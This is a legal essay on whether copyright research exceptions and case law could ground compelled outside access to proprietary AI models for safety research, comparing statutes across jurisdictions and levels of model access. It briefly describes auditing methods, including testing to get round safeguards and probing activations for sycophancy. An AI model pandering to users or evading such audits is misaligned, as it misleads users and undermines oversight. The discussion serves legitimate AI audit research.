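# Copyright research exceptions as a basis for compelled access to proprietary AI models for safety research

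## What copyright research exceptions do, and what access to an AI model means

A copyright research exception lets a researcher use a protected work without the owner's permission. The question is whether the reasons for such exceptions could also justify a law requiring AI developers to give independent safety researchers access to their proprietary models.

Copyright gives the author of a book, article, photograph or computer program control over copying it and over some other uses, such as publishing or adapting it. Authors often transfer that control to a publisher or an employer, and in most countries it lasts for at least fifty years after the author's death. Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, images or code, but not facts or ideas, so a chemist may use a melting point from a journal article without permission.

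Digital research fits this arrangement poorly because a computer must copy articles to look for patterns in them, while a person can read them without copying. Automated analysis of large bodies of text, images or data to find patterns is usually called text and data mining. Jisc's *Value and benefits of text mining*, a study of British universities from before Britain had a mining exception, found that even a reader with paid access could break the law by making the annotated copies that mining requires. The United Kingdom passed an exception in 2014 and the European Union in 2019, each with conditions on who may mine and for what purpose. The United States relies mainly on fair use, a doctrine that courts apply case by case.

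### Why the law makes room for research

One reason is that mining can produce new knowledge. The European Union (2019), in the preamble to its copyright directive, describes mining as a means of "gaining new knowledge and discovering new trends" that can particularly benefit researchers. Mining helps because far more is published than any research group can read. Jisc put the scholarly literature at 11,550 journals, which together add about 1.5 million articles a year.

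There was little evidence of the size of the benefit, though. Jisc could not find data solid enough to total the gains, because the legal restrictions it was studying had kept mining rare. The UK Government (2014), in its impact assessment for the British exception, could not quantify the costs to publishers either. Parliament legislated on the basis of arguments and examples. Advocates of access to AI models are in a similar position, since nobody can list in advance what outsiders would discover inside a model they cannot access.

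Research use also tends not to compete with the work. In 2011 Professor Ian Hargreaves, who reviewed intellectual property law at the British prime minister's request, recommended exceptions for new technological uses of this kind. UK Government's *The Government Response to the Hargreaves Review of Intellectual Property and Growth* agreed, saying that the law should encourage new uses that do not profit directly from the creative expression a work was made to provide. Someone who mines medical papers for links between genes and diseases does not produce a rival journal, and the publisher goes on selling subscriptions. The government acknowledged that some publishers saw mining licences as a business opportunity, but it was not persuaded that the restriction was necessary. Its later assessment expected the cost to any one publisher to be limited, because the exception covered only non-commercial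 research. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, some scholars went further and argued that copyright should reach only uses "of the work as the work", in which case mining would need no exception. European lawmakers still wrote an exception to provide legal certainty.

Another reason for research exceptions is the cost of getting permission from many rights holders. A UK Government news story on the Hargreaves reforms gave the example of researchers who wanted to mine 1,000 journals that might hold clues to treating malaria. Jisc traced the high cost of such projects to a "maze of licensing agreements" covering the collections. This reason applies poorly to AI, because a researcher who wants to study one company's model has only one owner to ask. The problem there is that the owner can refuse.

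The British government also did not think it right for copyright owners to hold what amounts to a veto over research of public benefit, such as medical text mining. That argument fits an AI developer that refuses access much better than the argument about paperwork does. But it applied only where the researcher had lawful access to the articles, so it concerned what people may do with material they can already reach.

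### A liberty to copy and a right to be let in

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished between privileges and claims, both of which are commonly called "rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines a privilege, also called a liberty, as something a person has when she has no duty not to do a thing. She has a claim, or claim-right, that somebody else do something if that person owes her a duty to do it. For example, anyone has a liberty to pick up a shell on the beach. An employee has a claim-right to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them.

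A research exception lets a library reader copy a page of a book without infringing copyright, but it puts no duty on the library to give the reader access. The library may still close on Sundays, turn away non-members or keep a manuscript in the vault. The reader would need a claim-right to access, which some law or contract would have to create.

A copyright research exception on its own gives researchers a liberty, meaning that it permits them to use a work but doesn't require anyone to provide it. Compelled access would give them a claim-right, because a developer would have a legal duty to let outside researchers study its model whether or not it agreed. Extending an exception from books to AI models would not create that duty. A legislature would have to impose it, and the reasons for research exceptions would have to be strong enough to justify a duty as well as a permission.

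Hargreaves wanted copyright exceptions that contracts could not override, and the UK Government agreed that contract terms should not bring back restrictions that an exception had removed. In Hohfeld's scheme this protection is an immunity, meaning that the owner lacks the power to change the reader's legal position. The immunity makes the reader's liberty to use a work more secure, but it does not give the reader access to the work.

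Compelled access would demand more of a private company than a right against interference does, because the company would have to provide staff and machines for outside researchers. People sometimes argue that rights against interference are generally easier to honour than rights to be given something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard reply, that the difference disappears once the state has to enforce both, because police and courts cost money too. That reply is weaker here, since taxpayers fund the police but the company would have to supply the access itself. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) name the strain on developers' staff as one of two main difficulties with wider access, along with security. They think companies can probably manage the extra work, for instance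 by following common protocols and appointing one person to deal with evaluators.

The vocabulary also matters in court. Craig (2017), in *Globalizing User Rights-Talk*, points out that judges may read an "exception" narrowly and may make the defendant prove a "defence", while a user can enforce a "right" even against the copyright owner. The Supreme Court of Canada has repeatedly called copyright exceptions "users' rights". Craig sees practical value in the phrase but worries that it could strengthen owners' claims of right and obscure the public interest. The copyright blog Copyhype, by contrast, uses Hohfeld's categories to criticise writers who call copyright a mere privilege and fair use a right. Under Hohfeld's definitions, calling something a right does not by itself create a claim-right to access, which exists only if someone else has a duty to provide that access.

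### What a proprietary model is made of

An AI model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns any input into a response. Training adjusts them step by step until the model produces good outputs. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with each input, while the weights normally stay fixed.

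A model is proprietary when its developer keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through a service, usually a website or a programming interface. The service may also include filters, often smaller models known as classifiers, that check a request before the model receives it and check the answer before the customer sees it. If a chatbot refuses a question about explosives, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model declined to answer or a filter blocked it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) criticizes testing from outside partly because testers cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

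Writers disagree about whether access to a model's internals includes the training data and the methods the developer used to select and clean it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of full access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says full access typically excludes it. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The separation is useful because a model's weights do not show in readable form what data it was trained on. A researcher who wants to know whether a dataset contained instructions for making a pathogen has to ask for the dataset, or at least for a way to search it.

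Much of this material can be a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. A publisher sells copies of a book and uses copyright to limit what buyers do with them, but a developer that sells only a model's outputs never hands over the model. The typical beneficiary of a research exception already has the article she wants to study, whereas nobody outside the company has the model's weights.

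### Three levels of access

Researchers study models in two broad ways: behavioural testing, which means giving a model inputs and examining its outputs, and interpretability, which means studying its inner workings, for example by looking for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With behavioural testing, she can try many conversations and report whether the answers shift, but a clean result covers only the conversations she tried. With access to the activations, she can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way, because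 the activations do not seem to contain the information it would need. However, a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues describe the methods as imperfect.

How much of this work a researcher can do depends on the access she has.

**Black-box access** means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, with no view of the inside. It is enough for standard test questions and for hand-written attempts to get round the safeguards. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because the results come from the actual system and the same procedure works on many different models. Some forms of black-box access give testers more than others. Charnock and colleagues include access before release, a view of the model's written reasoning, the option of switching off the filters, and versions without the training that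 makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can show that a failure exists by producing it, but they cannot show that a model has no failures, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

**Remote white-box access** lets a researcher inspect or change a model's internal workings without being able to take a copy of the model. She might send her analysis program to the developer's servers and get the results back, or work in a guarded room on the developer's premises. She can read activations and alter them to see what changes. She can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the output, and use them to find harmful inputs far more efficiently than by trial and error. She can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on her own examples, to see whether an ability that safety training appeared to remove is still there.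 Casper and colleagues call the version that runs through a programming interface "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of auditing techniques, it permits everything that unrestricted access does except copying the weights.

That comparison assumes an interface flexible enough for the research and secure enough to protect the weights. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described designing such interfaces as an open research problem. Some results that seem harmless, such as weights multiplied by activations, could let a user reconstruct the weights. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought the most protective tools, including secure enclaves (sealed computing environments that keep data hidden while a program works on it), would probably have to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

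**A copy of the weights**, the model's numerical parameters, lets a researcher run and change the model anywhere. She no longer depends on the developer's interface, logs or goodwill, and she can repeat an experiment years after the company has withdrawn the model. Unlike a scholar who mines a journal, she also comes away with a working version of the product, which she could use to offer a rival service if she had enough computing power.

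Many writers use "grey-box" for access between black-box and white-box, but they differ on what it includes. For Charnock and colleagues, it includes reading some activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it to mean having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system without the weights, which is the usual position of a business that builds on another company's model. A statute that promised researchers "grey-box access" would therefore leave much open to legal dispute. It is safer to specify what researchers may do and whether they may take away a copy.

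Opponents of compelled access have three main objections. The security objection is that every additional person or connection that can reach the weights gives thieves another way to steal them. The trade secret objection is that forced disclosure, even to researchers who promise silence, can destroy the secrecy that gives the information its value. The misuse objection is that a researcher, or someone who gets hold of her findings, could do harm with the model or with a method for defeating its safeguards.

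## The conditions that copyright statutes and treaties set for research uses

Copyright owners have long had worries of their own about researchers, mainly that copies will leak and that research uses will eat into sales. Lawmakers have responded by attaching conditions to research exceptions. The wording varies from country to country, but the conditions fall into seven kinds:

- The researcher test limits who may use an exception, for instance to universities or to bodies that no company controls.
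- The purpose test requires that the use serve research and not replace the work.
- The lawful-access condition restricts the exception to people who are already entitled to reach the work.
- The necessity test forbids taking more than the research needs.
- The market-harm test rules out uses that would damage the owner's normal exploitation of the work.
- The safeguards test requires researchers to hold copies securely and not pass them on.
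- The override rule settles whether contract terms or technical locks can take the exception away.

Few exceptions contain all seven conditions. American courts weigh several of them against each other, so a good research purpose can make up for copying a whole work. Most statutes elsewhere treat each condition as a requirement.

### Limits set by treaty

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, restricts the exceptions a country may create. Article 9(2) lets countries permit copying "in certain special cases" if the copying does not conflict with "a normal exploitation of the work" and does not "unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author". Lawyers call this the three-step test, and an exception has to pass every step. Article 13 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, extends the test to exceptions to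 the owner's other exclusive rights, such as public performance.

A WTO panel explained the three steps in 2000, in a dispute unrelated to research. The European Communities had challenged two exemptions in US law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying for it. The first covered small premises with household equipment. The second covered businesses below a certain floor area, and larger ones that used only a few loudspeakers and screens. The panel accepted the first exemption and found that the second failed all three steps.

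The WTO panel took "certain special cases" to mean that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in reach. A statute need not list every situation it covers, and the government need not prove that its policy is worthy. The panel found the US business exemption too wide because most American bars and restaurants, and nearly half of shops, qualified for it.

The panel said that an exception conflicts with "normal exploitation" when the free use competes with the ways owners ordinarily make money from the right and so deprives them of significant commercial gains. It counted both existing markets and those that could plausibly become important. On the last step, the panel accepted that every exception does owners some harm, but said the harm becomes unreasonable when the exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income.

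A mining exception for universities is narrow enough to pass the first step easily. The second step is harder to pass, because publishers can argue that mining licences are a plausible future market. A law that opened AI models to safety researchers would have to pass the same test to the extent that it limited copyright in the model, for example by letting researchers copy its code. A developer that sold research access, or planned to, could make the same argument as the publishers.

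### Fair use in the United States

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, which govinfo's *Limitations on exclusive rights* reproduces, names research among the purposes that can make a use fair, but a research purpose does not decide the case. A court must consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
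4. the effect on the work's potential market or value.

The court balances the fair use factors, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the person who copied the work bears the burden of proof. Some courts also consider whether that person had lawful access to the work. Fair use is not limited to researchers, so a company can claim it too.

The U.S. Copyright Office applied the fair use factors to university text mining in 2021 and again in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). It found that the purpose favoured the researchers, because looking for trends across thousands of novels is different from reading one, and the research was non-commercial. The nature of the works counted slightly against the researchers, because novels and films are at the core of what copyright protects. Copying whole works was reasonable because the analysis needed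 them. The research did not substitute for the originals, and the Office thought lost licence fees should count only when a use does substitute for them.

Security was relevant to the fourth fair use factor because a leaked collection of unlocked films would damage the market for them. The safeguards test is therefore part of the market-harm test in fair use, and a researcher who stores copies carelessly weakens her argument that making them was fair.

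The Copyright Office also gave considerable weight to the lack of suitable mining licences. Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, supported the researchers. Its *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* raises the concern that a use which is fair today could stop being fair once owners offer an adequate licence. Fair use can therefore permit researchers to do less as the market changes.

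### Statutes written for data mining

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires every member state to adopt two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

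Researchers may keep the copies they make under Article 3 if they store them with an appropriate level of security. Keeping copies matters, according to Wolters Kluwer, because other scientists can check a finding only if the data behind it still exist. Lawful access includes access through a subscription or an open licence, and access to works that are freely available online. Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable, so a publisher cannot use a subscription contract to forbid a university from mining. Article 7 also applies the three-step test to both mining exceptions.

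Article 4 allows anyone, including companies, to do any kind of mining, unless the owner opts out. The European Union gives machine-readable notices as an example of how owners can opt out for works online. Users may keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires, and Article 7 does not protect them from contract terms that conflict with the exception. Margoni and Kretschmer, in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, describe Articles 3 and 4 as mandatory for member states but only Article 3 as "imperative".

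Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the lawful-access condition complicates the use of Article 3 and may even make the article inoperable. A university that cannot afford a database, or whose subscription has lapsed, cannot use its right to mine that database.

The United Kingdom has two relevant exceptions in its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 29 permits "fair dealing" with a work for non-commercial research, provided that the researcher acknowledges the source where practical. Whether a dealing is fair depends largely on how much she takes and whether her use competes with the owner's. Section 29A, the mining exception added in 2014, lets anyone with lawful access to a work make a copy of it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher infringes copyright if she passes the copy to anyone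 else without the owner's authority or uses it for another purpose. Contract terms that would prevent either permitted use are unenforceable.

The British rule therefore covers a wide range of researchers, but only for non-commercial research. A retired engineer with library access qualifies, but a pharmaceutical company does not, however useful its work is.

Japan's exception depends almost entirely on the purpose of the use. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the listed examples. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, a condition close to the last step of the three-step test. The article does not require the user to be a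 researcher or explicitly require lawful access, and it covers commercial work.

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 also covers commercial users, but it has tighter conditions. The user must have lawful access to the work, and a user who bypasses a paywall does not. She may use the copy only for computational data analysis, and she may share it only so that others can verify her results or collaborate on research related to the analysis. Contract terms cannot exclude the exception.

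Authors Alliance observes that the laws of the European Union, Japan and Singapore permit uses well beyond scholarship, including the training of generative AI. AI developers there have benefited from exceptions to other people's copyright, which may strengthen the case for asking them to accept outside research in return, though none of the statutes makes the exceptions conditional on accepting such research.

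### The American text-mining exemption

The most detailed conditions are in an American rule about digital locks. Since 1998, section 1201 of the US Copyright Act has prohibited breaking the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD or an e-book. Because the ban can block copying that would itself be fair use, the Librarian of Congress may adopt temporary exemptions every three years on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

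The Librarian of Congress adopted two exemptions for university text mining in 2021, one for films and one for literary works, and amended both in 2024. The current text is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*. Only researchers at accredited non-profit colleges and universities, and students or IT employees working at their direction, may bypass the digital locks on these works. The institution must own a lawfully acquired copy of each work or hold a licence with no time limit, so an ordinary annual subscription is not enough. The literary exemption excludes computer programs, so a researcher could not use it to bypass the locks on AI software.

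A researcher may look at the works "solely to conduct text and data mining research or teaching". In 2021 the rule allowed viewing only to verify results. Researchers then showed the U.S. Copyright Office that some analysis depends on people labelling the material first. A University of Rochester librarian explained that a study of early LGBT characters in film and television needs a human viewer, because dialogue does not always identify them. Publishers and film companies replied that close viewing and annotation were not fair use and asked for a tighter limit. The Register of Copyrights sided with the researchers, as long as they watch or read the works to study them and not for their expressive value.

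A university must either agree on security measures with copyright owners or protect the collection in the way it protects "its own highly confidential information". In 2021 the Register thought a breach could do too much damage to let researchers choose their own measures. She hoped universities and owners would reach agreements, but by 2024 there was no sign of any, and the university's own standard had become the norm. Under that standard, the University of California, Berkeley, used servers on isolated networks with firewalls and intrusion detection.

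This standard is easy to apply because a university already knows how it protects medical records, but it also depends on how well the university protects them. Owners of films may find the standard adequate, but it does not account for how much damage a particular leak could do. Leaking an AI model's weights could do much more damage than leaking a collection of novels.

#### Access without copies

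Building a collection is expensive. Allison Cooper of Bowdoin College told the Copyright Office that only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant was spent on buying DVDs and breaking their digital locks, while most of the rest paid people to assemble a usable set of film clips. Under the 2021 rule, researchers at other institutions could use a finished collection only to collaborate on the same project or to replicate its results. A laboratory at the University of Chicago kept receiving requests from scholars who wanted to study other questions using its collection of American novels, such as how fiction represents climate, but it did not have the staff to join every project.

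In 2024 the researchers asked for permission to share collections for independent work. The Register distinguished between giving other researchers access to a collection and giving them a copy. Under the amended rule, a university may let researchers at other non-profit universities log in to a collection on its own servers, through a secure connection and with authenticated credentials, even if their institutions do not own the works. The host may not send them a copy, and they may not download one.

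Supporters of copying argued that some analysis needs powerful computers, and that working on them remotely through another university's system can be difficult. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the part of the US Commerce Department that the Register must consult, also favoured sharing between institutions, because those that received a collection would have to meet the same conditions.

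The Register was not persuaded, because it was unclear who would ensure that the recipient kept the files safe, and the proposal did not limit how many institutions could receive them or pass them on. She thought that distributing copies would meaningfully increase the risk of piracy, while access through a secure login would not. Under the fair use factors, she concluded that access was probably fair and distribution probably was not.

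This is the closest parallel in copyright law to the difference between remote white-box access to an AI model and a copy of its weights. It supports the idea that a law can give outsiders a great deal of freedom to analyze material without letting them take it away. The parallel is imperfect because the host of a text collection is another university, which wants the research to happen, while the natural host of a proprietary model is the developer whose product is being examined.

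#### The dispute over safeguards

The rule also lets owners ask universities how they protect the works. During the 2024 proceeding, trade associations for publishers and film studios sent universities such questions. The Association of American Publishers complained that none of the ten institutions it contacted had provided information confirming that safeguards were in place. The University of Virginia answered that it knew of no such collection on its campus. Emory University said the Motion Picture Association had not identified any work it owned in an Emory collection.

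The researchers replied that the rule gave copyright owners, not their associations, the right to ask. They also said that the letters had gone to the wrong people, since the film association had written to people who study texts and the publishers' association to people who study films. The associations had given large universities little time to answer. Nobody had reported a security breach involving a collection made under the exemption.

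The amended rule reflects valid points from both sides. A trade association may now ask on behalf of its members, and an owner needs only a reasonable belief that her work is in the collection. The old wording was awkward for owners, who could not know what a confidential collection contained. The Register added that a two-week deadline might be unreasonable, as might a request from an association of book authors about a film project. The publishers' evidence showed that the universities had not answered, not that they had no safeguards. The absence of reported breaches is also modest evidence, given only three years of use in a small field.

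The exemptions are temporary. Authors Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, filed in August 2026 with the Library Copyright Alliance, asks the Copyright Office to keep the literary exemption in place from October 2027 to October 2030. It reports that more researchers are relying on the exemption and that commercial mining products still do not offer the full range of texts researchers need.

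### Who counts as a researcher

Eligibility for the American exemption depends on whether the institution is an accredited non-profit university. The European definition also covers independent research bodies, so their links with industry matter. A German case has addressed those links.

LAION, a German non-profit association, published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each paired with a description of the image. Developers can use the dataset to train image generators. To build it, LAION downloaded the images and used software to discard those that did not match their descriptions. The downloaded images included a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website whose terms prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement.

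Kneschke argued that LAION promoted research without doing any, that commercial companies used the dataset, and that one company had influenced LAION by financing the work and placing employees in relevant positions. The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim in September 2024 under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3. The court defined research as the methodical pursuit of new knowledge and held that this includes preparatory steps, such as compiling data for later study. It considered the dataset non-commercial because LAION gave it away, regardless of how others used it. Under the German statute, Kneschke had to prove that a company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to the results, and he did not.

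The court also applied the three-step test. Kneschke argued that AI trained on the dataset would compete with photographers. The judges distinguished between compiling a dataset, training a model on it and generating images with the model. LAION had only compiled a dataset, and nobody could foresee at that stage what a later model would produce. The judges reasoned that hardly any mining would be lawful if possible future competition were enough to rule out the exception.

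In December 2025 Hamburg's higher court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, rejected Kneschke's appeal. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court held that compiling the dataset was applied research because it was methodical, verifiable work aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial use by others did not matter unless a company had decisive influence over LAION. The court also found that the general mining exception applied, because the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture. The lower court had leaned towards the opposite view without deciding the question. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

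The U.S. Copyright Office took a different approach in 2025, judging the copying by its ultimate goal. In its view, training a model is most "transformative", meaning furthest from the original purpose of the works, when the developer intends to use the model for research or in a closed system for a task that does not replace those works. Whether compiling a dataset is transformative depends on what the dataset is for, and the Office would consider different uses during development separately. Under this approach, a non-profit that compiled data for a company's commercial image generator could not rely on its charitable status alone, while the Hamburg courts would ask whether the company controlled the non-profit.

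Each approach has a weakness. Under the German approach, companies can benefit from copying that the research exception would not let them do themselves, as long as they stay independent of the organisation that does it. Under the American approach, a researcher must answer for someone else's plans, which may be vague when she starts.

The European test is the more useful model for AI safety research because it focuses on control. It disqualifies a laboratory only if a developer has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its findings. A laboratory would therefore be disqualified if a developer funded it, directed its work and received its findings first. An independent group that warned a developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing would still qualify, whereas a rule based only on early access would penalise the group for acting responsibly.

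### The tests by jurisdiction

"Not stated" means that the provision itself has no such condition, although other law may supply one.

| Test | US fair use | US text-mining exemption | EU Article 3 | EU Article 4 | UK section 29A | Japan Article 30-4 | Singapore section 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Anyone | Accredited non-profit universities | Research organisations and heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
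| Purpose | Weighed by the court | Scholarly mining and teaching | Mining for scientific research | Any mining | Non-commercial research only | Any use not aimed at enjoying the work | Computational data analysis |
| Lawful access | Considered by some courts | Owned copy, or licence with no time limit | Required | Required | Required | Not stated | Required |
| Necessity | Amount taken is weighed | Viewing only for the research | Copies kept for research | Copies kept only while mining needs them | Not stated | Only to the extent necessary | Not stated |
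| Market harm | Weighed by the court | Assessed when the rule is made | Three-step test | Three-step test | Not stated | No unreasonable prejudice to the owner | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Weighed with market harm | Same as the university's own confidential data; outsiders get no copies | Appropriate security | Time limit on keeping copies | No transfer of copies | Not stated | Sharing only for verification or collaboration |
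| Override | Contracts and locks can still block the use | Lifts the ban on breaking locks, but not contract terms | Contrary contract terms unenforceable | Owners can opt out | Contrary contract terms unenforceable | Not stated | Contrary contract terms void |

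## Whether an exception gives a right to be let in: statutes and court decisions

Most laws that permit data mining require lawful access to the material being mined. This requirement is the clearest legal argument against treating a research exception as a right of access, because it leaves the owner to decide whom to let in.

Some courts and legislatures have gone further to help readers and researchers. But in the main cases, the person who benefited already had the work in some form, such as a library book, a game cartridge or a leaked document, whereas outside researchers do not have a proprietary model's weights.

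### Fair use and encrypted films

The clearest American authority against a right of access is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and a program called DeCSS could remove the encryption. Eric Corley posted the program on the website of the hacker magazine he ran. The studios sued under the part of section 1201 that bans distributing tools for breaking digital locks. Corley argued that the ban was unconstitutional because it eliminated fair use.

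The court called this an "extravagant claim". The defendants were not making fair use of any film themselves, and there was little evidence that the ban had stopped anyone else from doing so. The judges also wrote that no court had held fair use to be "a guarantee of access to copyrighted material" for copying by the user's preferred technique or in the original format. A critic could still quote the dialogue or point a camcorder at the screen.

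The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The judges were considering people who could already watch a film and wanted a better copy, not people to whom the owner had denied all access. They also left open how far the Constitution protects fair use.

An AI developer could still use the camcorder argument from *Corley* and say that anyone with an account can already test the model by reading its answers. But those answers do not show the activations that produced them, whereas a camcorder records the same film at lower quality. That difference is a good reason for a legislature to give researchers more access than an account provides. It does not help researchers in court, because nothing in *Corley* would let a judge order a studio to provide a film.

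### Users' rights over works already in hand

The Supreme Court of Canada was much more generous to users in *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Several publishers sued the Law Society, which regulates lawyers in Ontario, because its library photocopied extracts from legal materials on request. The court held that the copying was fair dealing, called fair dealing a "user's right" and said that judges must not interpret it restrictively. It also interpreted "research" broadly, to include a lawyer's work for paying clients.

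On that reading, a safety researcher at a for-profit company could qualify. But the Law Society's library copied books from its own collection, and the publishers did not have to supply any. The decision strengthened the freedom to copy but did not create a right to demand the material from publishers.

A German library won a similar case ten years later. In *Technische Universität Darmstadt v Eugen Ulmer KG* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an exception that lets libraries show works from their collections on dedicated terminals for research or private study. The university had scanned a history textbook it owned. The publisher, Ulmer, had offered to sell the university an electronic edition and argued that the exception did not apply once a library had received a reasonable offer.

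The judges held that only a licence both sides had agreed to could displace the exception, because otherwise an owner could defeat it by making an offer. They also held that countries may let libraries scan books for the terminals, even though the exception mentions only showing them. The right to show the books would be largely meaningless without an "ancillary right" to scan them.

Both points would be useful to someone drafting a law on access to AI models. A developer should not be able to escape a statutory duty simply by offering researchers a voluntary programme on its own terms. And if a law gives researchers a right to study a model, the ancillary-right reasoning supports reading that right to include the necessary technical steps, such as recording activations. But the Court of Justice of the European Union added one permission to another for a library that already owned the book,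 and the publisher, Ulmer, did not have to provide anything.

The court also held that the exception for terminals covered reading a book on a terminal, but not printing it or saving it to a USB stick. Countries could allow printing and saving under other exceptions if the conditions for those exceptions were met, including fair compensation.

#### When the owner has refused access

One European case is especially relevant to AI because it began with a refusal on security grounds. The German government sends selected members of parliament weekly reports on the army's operations abroad. In 2012 the newspaper group Funke Medien asked for eleven years of these reports. The government refused because disclosure could harm the security interests of the armed forces. The group obtained many of the reports anyway, by unknown means, and published them as the "Afghanistan papers". The government then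 sued for copyright infringement.

In *Funke Medien v Germany* (2019), the Court of Justice doubted that copyright protected purely factual reports but left the German courts to decide. It also held that freedom of the press cannot justify exceptions beyond those listed in EU copyright law, but that national courts must interpret the listed exceptions in a way that respects fundamental rights. Publishing the reports might fall under the exception for news reporting.

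Copyright became relevant only after the newspaper had the documents, and the copyright case gave it no way to challenge the refusal of its original request for access. The news exception does not expressly require a newspaper to have obtained the material lawfully, so the newspaper could still rely on it. A researcher with leaked model weights might likewise have a defence to a copyright claim, but she would still face trade secret law, and a legislature could hardly rely on leaks to supply a research programme.

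The same judges decided *Spiegel Online v Volker Beck* (2019) on the same day. Beck, a German politician, had given newspaper editors an old manuscript to show that a publisher had altered his views, but had not agreed to let them publish it. The news website Spiegel Online published it with an article arguing that he had misled the public. The court held that a country may not deny a reporter the news exception just because the reporter could reasonably have asked for permission first. But the quotation exception applies only if the work has already been lawfully made available to the public in that specific form. The weights of a proprietary model would not meet that condition because the developer has never released them.

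In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a doctoral thesis on copyright and machine learning, White (2025) describes how the European court has come to treat exceptions as independent rights of users. This strengthens users' position in a lawsuit, but neither of the 2019 decisions required an owner to disclose anything.

### Duties to unlock a work

European law sometimes requires an owner to act. Under Article 6(4) of Directive 2001/29, the EU's general copyright directive, member states must ensure that owners give people the means to benefit from certain exceptions if digital locks prevent them from doing so and the owners have not solved the problem voluntarily. These exceptions include non-commercial scientific research, and the 2019 directive extended the duty to data mining.

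This is a claim-right in Hohfeld's terms. For example, a publisher whose encryption stops a university from mining its articles might have to supply unlocked files. The rule shows that European copyright law can impose positive duties on copyright owners for the sake of research.

Under Article 6(4), the owner has to unlock a file only for a researcher who already has legal access to the work, so the duty does not help researchers who lack access. The original rule also excludes works supplied online, on demand and under a contract, as most electronic journals are. The 2019 directive lifted that exclusion for text and data mining. Computer programs fall outside Article 6(4) because a separate directive covers them.

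Under section 296ZE of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, a person who cannot use an exception because of a digital lock may complain to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who may direct the copyright owner to provide a way to use it. If the owner disobeys, the complainant can sue. The complainant must have lawful access to the work, and the section does not apply to computer programs or to works supplied online on demand under agreed terms.

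A safety researcher would fail on several of these points. She has no lawful access to the weights and uses the model through an online service under contract. If the model counts as a computer program, both rules exclude it. The British procedure is still a useful design, because a public authority hears the complaint and can order a specific remedy. White considers this kind of procedure the closest existing parallel to the access right he proposes for AI software.

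### Reverse engineering

Software developers faced a similar problem long before modern AI. Companies usually sell programs as machine code, which people can hardly read. Competitors and customers who wanted to know how a program worked had to copy it to reverse-engineer it.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a US appeals court held that copying a program is fair use when it is the only way to reach the program's unprotected ideas and functions and the person has a legitimate reason to study them. Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's console without a licence, so it bought a console and some game cartridges, translated the machine code into a readable form, and worked out what a game needed to run. Looking for dangerous behaviour would probably be a legitimate reason too.

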